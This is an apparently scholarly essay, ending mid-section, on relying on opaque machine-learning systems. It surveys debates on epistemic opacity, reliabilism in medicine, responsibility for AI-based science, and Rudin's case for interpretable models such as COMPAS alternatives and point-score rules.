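# Relying on black-box AI: what people must know to control it and justify its decisions

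## Depending on systems that nobody can follow

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Many of the most accurate artificial intelligence (AI) systems are black boxes. Most of them are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until it fits a large collection of examples, so no programmer writes the model's rules. Banks use such models to estimate credit risk, hospitals to read scans, and carmakers to steer cars. The people who rely on these models usually have some evidence that they work, but they know why much less often. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters.

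Suppose a bank teller enters a loan applicant's income, date of birth and home address into a model, which returns a risk score of 0.794, and an employee in the back office turns the application down. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) works through a case like this role by role, and the people involved need to know largely different things. The lender has to know that 0.794 is a high score and, to make sense of the refusal, that applicants with high scores have tended not to repay. The customer wants to know which facts about her counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake or improve her chances when she applies again. A judge hearing a discrimination claim has to find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the score. The teller needs to know at least to enter the year first in the date of birth.

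The wrong information helps none of them. The law professor Nita Farahany imagines a rejected credit card applicant who is given the "transparent" explanation that the system was a deep neural network with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training data. The applicant can do nothing with that. Her example isn't typical of lending in the United States, where the law requires lenders to tell people they turn down which features of the application weighed most, and lenders typically use simpler models that let them do so. Many other fields have no such rule.

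The philosopher Manuel Carabantes argued in 2020 that AI poses a control problem because the machine-learning models that predict best are also the most opaque, and advanced industrial societies demand such models in more and more domains as they computerize. Some researchers dispute the trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the problem remains even if they are right, because institutions keep buying systems they cannot follow.

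### Why a trained network is hard to follow

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result goes to the next layer, which does the same. Suppose the bank's model takes ten facts about an applicant and has two inner layers of a hundred units each, leading to one output. Leaving aside a few minor terms, it has 10 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 11,100 weights. Anyone with access can print them out, but there is no weight for "unstable job" or "too much debt". The applicant's income affects the score through all hundred units of the first layer, and the size of its effect can depend on the other nine facts. This example is tiny compared with large language models, which have tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

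The engineers who built the model are not much better able to follow it. Zednik explains that they choose the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, and that training then sets the weights. Much of the method's value comes from training, which can find solutions that no engineer would have thought of. But because the engineers did not choose the weights, they cannot simply say what a weight is for.

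In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) looks for the property that makes these networks hard to follow. He takes a model that everybody regards as readable, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), adds one property of neural networks at a time, and asks whether the result is still readable. He finds that size makes a model unreadable. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, even though each condition is simple. Nonlinearity alone does not have this effect, since people can follow an income tax with a threshold, which is nonlinear. Neither do continuous values, or inner variables that combine several inputs, as when physicists treat volume times density as mass.

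Søgaard calls this inference-opacity: experts cannot tell by inspection why, in general, an input leads to a particular output. He separates it from training-opacity, where experts cannot tell how the training data produced the weights. Training-opacity has a different source. Networks train on small batches of data in random order, the outcome can depend heavily on that order, and usually nobody records it. Even a network with two weights can therefore have a history that nobody can reconstruct. Søgaard argues from worked cases and concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. Still, his argument explains why some popular remedies disappoint. Engineers can often delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but in the bank's toy model that would leave 555, still far more than a loan officer can hold in mind.

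Søgaard also compares networks with the people they might replace. He imagines Mary, a doctor who by coincidence has only ever seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. When the next patient with bushy eyebrows complains of poor breathing at night, she may diagnose apnea partly because of the eyebrows, and she may not know that she is doing it. Asking her could not settle the matter, whereas every step of a network's computation can be inspected, although the amount of it is overwhelming. So a bank that replaces a loan officer with a network does not lose a transparent decision-maker. But a loan officer can answer for a refusal and face consequences for it, and a network cannot. Unless the bank names somebody who will, it loses accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to answer for the decision.

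### Opaque to whom

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. What counts as relevant varies between agents. For example, one mathematician needs a certain step to accept a proof, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Humphreys traces the novelty of computer simulation to the 1940s, when scientists first used electronic computers to run Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by repeated random sampling. From then on, there were steps between theory and result that no human could inspect.

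Physicists used the simulations anyway. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) concludes from this that a method can be inscrutable without being less useful. It also adapts Humphreys's idea to practical decisions, calling a process opaque when the person who must decide cannot examine its steps in time. Opacity then becomes partly a practical drawback to weigh against the value of the output.

Some such weighing is necessary because the definition requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, and by that standard a car's brakes are opaque to nearly every driver. To identify a problem with relying on an opaque model, one must also say who the person is and what they are trying to do. Facchini and Termine say that what people mean when they call an AI system opaque depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. By contrast, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining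 Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the person looking. But treating opacity as relative to the person is the useful approach for deciding what a lender, a customer or a judge must find out.

In a much-cited 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity at which algorithms operate. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of epistemic opacity, points out that the third source is closest to what Humphreys meant by the term. It also criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself.

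Her division matters because the remedies differ. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither makes a billion weights easier to follow. The obstacles also differ among the people in the loan case. The customer faces all of them, a bank that bought its model from a vendor may face secrecy as well as complexity, and the vendor's own engineers face only complexity.

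### Knowing that it works and knowing why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. According to the package insert for Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, how its active ingredient, modafinil, promotes wakefulness is unknown. Regulators approved the drug anyway. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, begins with this insert and explains how a drug can be approved without a known mechanism. Companies test substances on animals, take the promising ones into human trials, and win approval if the trials go well, without anyone having to produce a theory of how the drug works.

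Doctors who prescribe modafinil know that it works, in the sense that they have good grounds to believe it usually does what it is for. To know why it works, they would have to understand what produces the effect well enough to say when it would be different or fail. Zittrain calls this gap intellectual debt. Society uses an answer now and leaves the explanation for later, and sometimes the explanation never comes. Aspirin was discovered in 1897, but for most of a century nobody could explain how it worked. Zittrain argues that machine learning extends this way of finding things out from drugs to almost every field of inquiry.

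Zittrain accepts using some things without knowing why they work. It would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, and nobody needs a theory of why a machine-generated pizza recipe tastes good. He worries about relying on more and more answers that nobody can explain. People who do not know why a model works find it hard to predict how it will perform on unusual inputs. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a human, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They then painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle.

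Debts can also combine. Zittrain recounts how two booksellers on Amazon each set the price of the same biology book by formula, one at 99.83% of the rival's price and the other at 127.059%. Each full round of adjustments multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. The story doesn't fully support his point, because neither seller appears to have used machine learning, and both formulas were so simple that a biologist worked them out from the listings. Nobody had foreseen how the formulas would interact, which is a real danger, but it also exists in systems that people can understand.

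He worries most about the effect on science. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that no theory explains, while the researchers who might supply a theory never learn that the answers exist. He proposes a public record, like a balance sheet, of where society depends on unexplained answers. He would also open the data and algorithms to academics once they reach a certain level of public use.

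How strongly the comparison with medicine supports using a black-box system depends on how the system was tested. A drug reaches patients after controlled trials on people. But a credit model may have been tested only by comparing its scores with old repayment records, and in that case the comparison offers weak support for relying on it.

People use the question "why does it work?" to ask at least three things. An engineer with a faulty model usually wants to know which weights or inner variables carry the input to the output. Other people want to know what the model responds to in the world. Zednik, who takes his scheme from David Marr's work on explaining vision, reserves the word "why" for this second question. He illustrates it with an old, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The network sorted the pictures correctly, but it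 did so by weather, because all the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The third question, about justification, is what makes the output a good reason to believe or do something.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An engineer could print every weight of the tank network without learning that it relied on the weather, while a picture highlighting the most influential pixels might reveal this immediately. Zednik describes this kind of understanding as often a matter of "looking out" at the environment. Knowing what a system responds to also does not settle whether to act on its output. Suppose the bank finds that its scores respond to foreign birth, and that the correlation with unpaid loans is genuine. The bank then has grounds to believe the score but, where the law forbids discrimination by origin, no right to use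 it. Doctors, by contrast, have good reason to prescribe modafinil but no account of how it works. Anybody who insists on knowing why before trusting a black box should therefore say which question they want answered, and much of the disagreement over explanation arises because people have not done this.

### What control requires

"Control" has been used just as loosely. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that writers on AI often discuss losing control without defining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who plays the lottery honestly doesn't control whether they win, because they can't win reliably.

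Defined this way, control means getting what one set out to get, and power over a machine is at most a means to that end. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. Control also belongs to a particular person or organization and applies at a particular level. The bank may keep its losses where it wants them while an applicant loses any say over her finances. It may also misjudge a particular loan and still be in control of its lending as a whole.

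Chin and colleagues argue that reaching a goal in a changing world requires a control loop: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to see what the intervention changed. In the bank's case, sensing means collecting applications and repayment records, and deciding means scoring applicants and choosing a cut-off. Interventions range from refusing one loan to withdrawing the model.

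Their running example is a thermostat set to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The person who set it can control the temperature without knowing whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a microchip, because she can read the temperature, tell when it is wrong, and turn the dial or call a technician.

It works only under certain conditions, though. The heating has to be strong enough for a blizzard, and the thermostat has to take readings often enough to keep up with changes in temperature. The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this requirement requisite variety, meaning that a system needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances its surroundings produce. Chin and colleagues also cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which holds that a good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates. Here that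 thing is the room, so the theorem doesn't require a model of the thermostat. By the same reasoning, a bank that uses a credit model to regulate its losses need not know how the credit model works inside. But if the bank has to regulate the credit model itself, by correcting it, restricting it or switching it off, it needs a picture of how the model will behave, including with applicants unlike any in the records. The theorem doesn't settle whether testing can supply that picture or whether the bank has to understand the mechanism.

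The thermostat is also an unusually easy case. It has one goal, and everyone in the room can check within minutes whether it has been met. A bank, though, may wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad. It seldom learns that a refusal was a mistake, because the person it refused had no loan to repay. And no instrument measures whether a refusal was fair. People can control a system without knowing how it works, but they need good measurements of its results, and these are often lacking where black boxes are spreading.

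### Six views

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to require of a black box before relying on it. Some hold that a proven record is enough, often citing reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Advocates of interpretable models reply that serious decisions need models simple enough for a person to see how they reach each output. Many researchers in explainable AI assume that black boxes can remain in use because a separate method can explain their outputs afterwards. Others argue that the person subject to a decision is owed reasons for it, however accurate the system may be. Others would give control to overseers, auditors and courts, provided that they meet certain conditions, including epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation they are deciding on. Some hold that certain decisions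 should not be handed over to such systems at all, either because delegating them is irrational or because a person ought to make them.

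## The view that a proven record is enough

Suppose a doctor and a black-box system examine the same 100 patients for a disease. The system is right about 90 of them and the doctor about 80. If the doctor overrules the system whenever they disagree, she will get 20 patients wrong, ten more than if she always defers to it. This is true whether or not anyone can explain how the system works.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the appeal of AI preemptionism, which rests on the same thought. On this view, people do best to adopt the answer of an authority that reliably outperforms them and let it replace their own reasons. The doctor could beat the system only if she could tell in which disagreements she is right. People who ask for explanations often hope that one would let her do that. Defenders of a proven record can reply that this hope also needs evidence, and that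 the system's 90 correct answers are already evidence for trusting it.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in 2019. He starts from an ancient Greek ideal of expertise called *techne*, a productive skill backed by a theory that lets a master explain why each step is correct. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they know which loads and materials matter to a bridge and can explain each choice in its design. Critics of black boxes expect the same of doctors and of the machines that advise them.

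London replies that medicine has seldom worked this way. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which doctors have used for half a century to steady patients' moods, though it is still unclear why it works. Aristotle knew of healers who prescribed chicken because they had learned from experience that it kept people healthy, without knowing that lean meat in general does. He thought such people often got better results than those who knew only the theory.

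London's strongest examples are cases in which doctors relied on a false theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants. In another case, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in a trial developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. The organizers stopped the trial early. Researchers usually have some explanation of why a new drug should work, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London concludes that in medicine the results of careful tests are often more trustworthy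 than the theories meant to explain them.

Like Søgaard, London doubts that doctors' reasoning is easier to inspect, for instance when they adjust a treatment for patients who are older or sicker than the people in the trials. A computer model's accuracy is at least easy to measure. London therefore thinks anyone who prefers a simpler but less accurate model has to show some benefit that makes up for the patients that model will harm.

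London would limit each system to the specific tasks on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions. He wants developers to use several data sets and to look for the limits beyond which a system is no longer accurate. Before hospitals adopt a system, he wants trials that compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. A high score on stored cases does not show whether patients do better when their doctors see the system's output.

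*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points to two more differences between algorithms and aspirin. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, but many algorithms change as they take in new data, so a trial of last year's version may not cover this year's. Also, aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, but people decide how an algorithm works, so a company that builds an opaque model when it could have built a readable one can be asked to defend that choice. Opponents of black boxes still cannot ignore the comparison with drugs, and Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, gives special attention to London's lithium example as an objection to his own argument.

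### Justification from outside the algorithm

London argues mainly from cases. The theory that fits them best is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, someone with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is there, because her sight is usually right, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Philosophers call such theories externalist because what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness.

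Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the idea to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. He contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an output:

- **Through access to the inner path.** Somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
- **Through reliability.** A reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators.

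"True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán also distinguishes reliability from a track record. He uses "reliability" for a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has never processed. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but it can be misleading.

Durán had defended the same theory for medicine with the ethicist Karin Jongsma. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They hold that hospital staff are justified in trusting the next dose because the system is reliable, and they borrow a formal statement of the idea from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek. In symbols, it comes to this:

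P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | an unreliable process that was lucky so far)

The inequality is hard to dispute, but it doesn't set a minimum level of reliability. A dosing system that is right 60% of the time satisfies it when the lucky alternative is right 50% of the time, and no hospital should use either. The reliability required has to depend on what happens when the system is wrong.

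Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on access to a black box's inner steps. If engineers write a second program to show which variables the black box used, a doctor needs a reason to believe its report. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor has the same problem with it as with the black box. This argument works against explanations produced by a separate opaque program, but not against a model simple enough to read directly, because that model needs no second program.

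Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz and colleagues noticed that this conflicts with the pair's main claim. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma instead say that computational reliabilism is an alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

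### What counts as a sign of reliability

If nobody examines an algorithm's inner workings, the evidence of its reliability has to come from elsewhere. Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. One is technical performance, which includes validation. For example, researchers can compare a system's forecasts of the course of a disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Past failures also count. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested its software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

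Another type concerns scientific practice, in particular whether the builders put established knowledge into the algorithm. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. It uses a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and it picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Durán imagines a twin system that arrives at the same drug by analysing data without any of this knowledge. He thinks researchers should not accept the twin's answer until they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and seen how the drug did in clinical trials.

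The remaining type is social, where other experts examine, dispute and try to replicate the results. After the baricitinib finding came out, a group of doctors warned that the drug blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses, which could make it dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The original researchers largely accepted this. The dispute narrowed the range of patients for whom anyone should believe the system's answer, but did not refute it.

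According to Durán, good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient, and the weight of each indicator depends on the context. He admits that he has no general way to rank indicators or to settle conflicts between them. A bank deciding whether to trust its credit model would therefore have a useful list of things to check, but no standard for deciding whether the model had passed. Much of the list goes beyond the model's record of right answers and concerns what people know about the subject and who has checked the work.

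### The network that judged faces

Durán's test case shows why he wants more than a score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and about 730 showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.9540, and Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

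Durán mistakenly reads the score as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time. The figure is the area under a curve (AUC). The curve plots how many criminals a network catches against how many innocent people it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for calling somebody a criminal moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, so the network ranked about 95 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. The share of correct answers depends on which cut-off is chosen.

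The difference matters in practice. If the scores of both groups form bell curves of the same width, an area of 0.954 means that a cut-off halfway between the curves would classify about 88% of each group correctly. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals, the network would flag about 88 of the criminals, but also about 12% of the other 9,900, or nearly 1,200 people. Only about 7% of the people flagged would be criminals, so it would be badly wrong to read 0.954 as a 95% chance that a flag is right.

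Wu and Zhang did check whether their network had merely memorized its examples. They assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random, with equal probability, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, with a false negative rate of about 51% and a false positive rate of nearly 50%, as coin tossing would give. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so a high score would have meant that the procedure was flawed. The result therefore suggests that the original photographs contained some real pattern that correlated with the labels.

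Shuffling the labels cannot show what the pattern was, because it breaks their link with the lighting, the camera or the clothes as well as with the shape of a mouth. Wu and Zhang say that they dealt with such differences separately, and the score stayed about as high when they changed the network's design. But a network with a new design can pick up the same irrelevant pattern if it is trained on the same pictures. Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of faces.

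Durán also rejects the network for a reason he thinks holds however accurate it is. What counts as a crime depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, and Wu and Zhang used nothing that researchers have learned about any of these. He needs to know only that the network received faces and that nobody has good grounds for thinking a face shows who is a criminal, so he can reach this verdict without examining the network's weights. So far, he is demanding knowledge of the world rather than of why the network gives its outputs.

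The verdict fits badly with Durán's own definition, though. If the network did sort new faces correctly most of the time, it would satisfy the first half of his test for reliability. He could insist that an output must also fit established science, but then reliability alone would no longer justify trusting it, and the doctors who first relied on lithium's results would not have been justified either. It is better to treat background knowledge as evidence about how the network would do elsewhere. Since nothing that researchers know connects faces with crime, the high score probably comes from something peculiar to these photographs and would disappear with others. This reading keeps his theory intact and explains why a face-reading network needs far more evidence than one that looks for tumours in scans.

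Durán also compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed how they move. The comparison supports the opposing view at least as strongly, because an astronomer could rely on Ptolemy's tables to point an instrument and went wrong only if he took their success as proof of the theory.

The faces are an easy case because the whole input is suspect. A hospital record is harder, since it contains both symptoms and details such as which scanner took the image. People know from medicine that the symptoms matter to the diagnosis and the scanner does not, but they don't know from medicine which of the two a model uses. They still have to find out what the model responds to, which is part of what people mean when they ask why it works. Durán concedes something close to this in a footnote, saying that a post-hoc explanation might show that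 the network ignored the scientifically relevant features. But people can often find this out without examining the model's inner workings, for instance by testing it on patients from hospitals with different scanners.

### Beliefs that could easily be false

Some philosophers think a doctor can believe a correct output from a well-tested system and still lack knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment forms a true belief about the time, but only by luck. Many philosophers conclude that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, and they call this condition safety.

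Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply a version of it to a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but systems can malfunction, he cannot check this particular output, and a mistake would be serious. Schmidt and colleagues argue that, from the doctor's standpoint, his belief could easily be false, so even if it is true, he is right by luck and does not have knowledge.

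A reliabilist can grant this with little loss, because Durán's definitions concern justified belief, and doctors often have to act on less than knowledge. A prediction that cancer will return is a matter of probability anyway. The objection may also rule out much of what doctors are ordinarily thought to know. A doctor cannot check a laboratory's blood count by looking at the patient, the laboratory's machine may be faulty, and the stakes may be just as high. If these conditions rule out knowledge, the doctor does not know the patient's blood count either.

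The obvious answer is that laboratories can detect faults, because they run control samples and technicians can tell when a machine has drifted. This is a good answer, but it supports better detection of malfunctions, and explaining every output is only one possible way to achieve that. Durán and Jongsma had already allowed for others. They accept a critic's suggestion that estimates of a system's uncertainty about a given case could count as a reliability indicator. They also say that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the procedure in question, and must understand the input data and its quality. These measures make errors easier to notice, but the objection of Schmidt and colleagues still applies when a system gives a wrong output with high confidence for a patient who looks ordinary.

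### From belief to action

A doctor who knows that the cancer will return must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a justified belief in the output is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies might never fall ill. Both groups accept the prediction and think they are putting safety first.

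Véliz and colleagues accept this gap between believing and acting, but they doubt that the two are as separate in medicine as the argument requires. An algorithm that diagnoses a condition may contain a judgement about which bodies count as normal, and one that recommends chemotherapy may depend on one about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. If the algorithm is opaque, the patient and the doctor cannot tell whether it contains such a judgement, and the patient cannot give properly informed consent. A record of accurate recommendations would not help her, because somebody had to decide what counted as accurate.

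Durán and Jongsma had considered a similar worry about patients whose values differ from those built into a system. They blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity. They say a system should rank suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose by her own values. This works well if the system forecasts a clearly defined outcome. A doctor can tell a patient that one treatment gives the better chance of living five years and another causes less pain, without knowing how the network produced the figures. But a ranking needs a standard, and a network trained on doctors' past choices may rank treatments by a mixture of values that nobody wrote down. The proven-record view is therefore stronger for forecasts than for recommendations, because with a recommendation people also need to know what the system's builders counted as success.

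### Who answers for the instrument

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) objects in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the whole approach leaves out responsibility. The argument starts from the fact that no scientist can check everything colleagues contribute. Many philosophers conclude that science depends on trust, by which they mean something stronger than reliance. We may be disappointed when a rope we rely on breaks, but only a person can betray us. A scientist trusts that her colleagues followed accepted procedures and made acceptable choices, for instance about which kind of error to risk, and they must answer for it if they did not.

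Instruments have fitted into this picture because someone understood each one. When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that opaque AI does not fit, because no one understands such a system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for how it classifies data. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use these systems, but objects that they treat trust as if it were reliance and say nothing about who is responsible. Her objection would stand even if such a system were nearly always right.

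In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) answers that she asks too much of a responsible person. She takes responsibility for a system to require a full understanding of how it works inside, while he thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that parents often have to pay for the damage a three-year-old does, although nobody can follow what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists cannot follow everything in their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no researchers could be responsible for their own conclusions.

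The example of the child is not enough to support Peters's argument. It shows that people can be liable for what they do not understand, but no scientist would accept a three-year-old's observations just because the parents had agreed to pay for mistakes. His point about researchers is stronger, because science does trust people whose minds are opaque. In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen says that scientists can state publicly what others need to judge a conclusion. Someone who classifies data must be able to describe the basis of the classification on request and explain the criteria for individual cases. A researcher cannot do this if an opaque system does the classifying. She adds that developers may still be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building such a tool.

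Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, takes up the demand for public reasons. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites the plaques she noticed, her training on thousands of scans, and her accurate record. These are good reasons, although nobody can be sure the plaques alone led her to the diagnosis. Peters thinks the same kind of reasons can support a black box's decisions if developers supply a post-hoc explanation that highlights the important features and then test it, for instance by masking those features and seeing whether performance drops. Some uncertainty will remain, but he thinks trust comes in degrees.

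Peters's answer defends the use of opaque AI in science by giving up the idea that a proven record is enough. He says reliability is only one of the things scientists need before they can trust developers. The models must be accurate, AI experts must have verified and validated them, and scientists in the field must help design and update them. Developers must keep monitoring and constraining the models. The accompanying explanations must also be understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful enough to what the models do.

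Others defend a position closer to Durán's. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, supports the claim that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis. *Of opaque oracles* replies directly to Koskinen and offers AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample from scientific practice. AlphaFold2 is a favourable case for the proven-record view because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. Where no such comparison is possible, scientists have only the developers' word that the system is reliable, and Koskinen's question of who can answer for it becomes much harder to avoid.

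## The view that serious decisions need models people can read

People can answer for a decision much more easily if they can read how the model behind it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models that are readable from the start when lives or liberty are at stake. She thinks this usually doesn't reduce accuracy.

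Rudin calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps the formula secret. The builders of an interpretable model restrict its form so that people can follow it. For a table of facts such as a loan application, this usually means a short model, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Machine learning developed through tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the stakes are low. In medicine or criminal justice, even one mistake may be unacceptable.

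Rudin objects to using a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

An explanation can also match the black box's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data.

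The dilemma applies to explanations that are meant to reproduce the whole model. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have got her the loan, whatever goes on inside the model. Rudin objects that another change, such as getting a better-paid job, might have been easier for her, and the lender doesn't know which change would be easier. This makes the explanation less useful, though it is still true.

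### A model that fits on a card

With Berk Ustun, Rudin published a rule for predicting whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, a further point for a longer record, one point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one point for being 18 to 24 on release. It takes away a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The total gives the risk:

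| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

An invented prisoner, aged 22, has one prior arrest, for drinking in the street, which broke a local ordinance. He gets no points for his number of arrests, one for the ordinance and one for his age, so his score is 2 and his risk of arrest is 73.1%. At 30 he would have scored 1, a risk of 50%, and at 40 he would have scored 0, a risk of 26.9%. The table follows the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

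A parole board that thinks 73.1% is far too high for a man with one arrest over a beer can see which two points to question. It can also see that the rule ignores the job waiting for him, and decide how much the job should count.

An algorithm found the rule, which looks like something a person made up. The algorithm tries whole numbers from −10 to 10 as the points for each available fact, and looks for the combination with the lowest total of prediction error and a penalty for each fact used. With only 20 facts there are 21^20 combinations, or about 3 × 10^26, so the search needs shortcuts. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

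### COMPAS and a three-line rule

US courts use COMPAS in bail and parole decisions, and it was at issue in the case *State v. Loomis*. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a rule that another algorithm, CORELS, learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
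- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Rudin and four colleagues compared rule lists of this kind with COMPAS in ten tests on records held back from training. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Results varied between tests with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points, so the half-point gap is too small to show that either method was more accurate. Both wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people. A readable rule can be just as unfair as a secret one, although it is easier to see what information it uses.

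Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy, but not that a three-line model can match any complex one. Her claim about complexity rests more on other studies, in which readable models predicted rearrest about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

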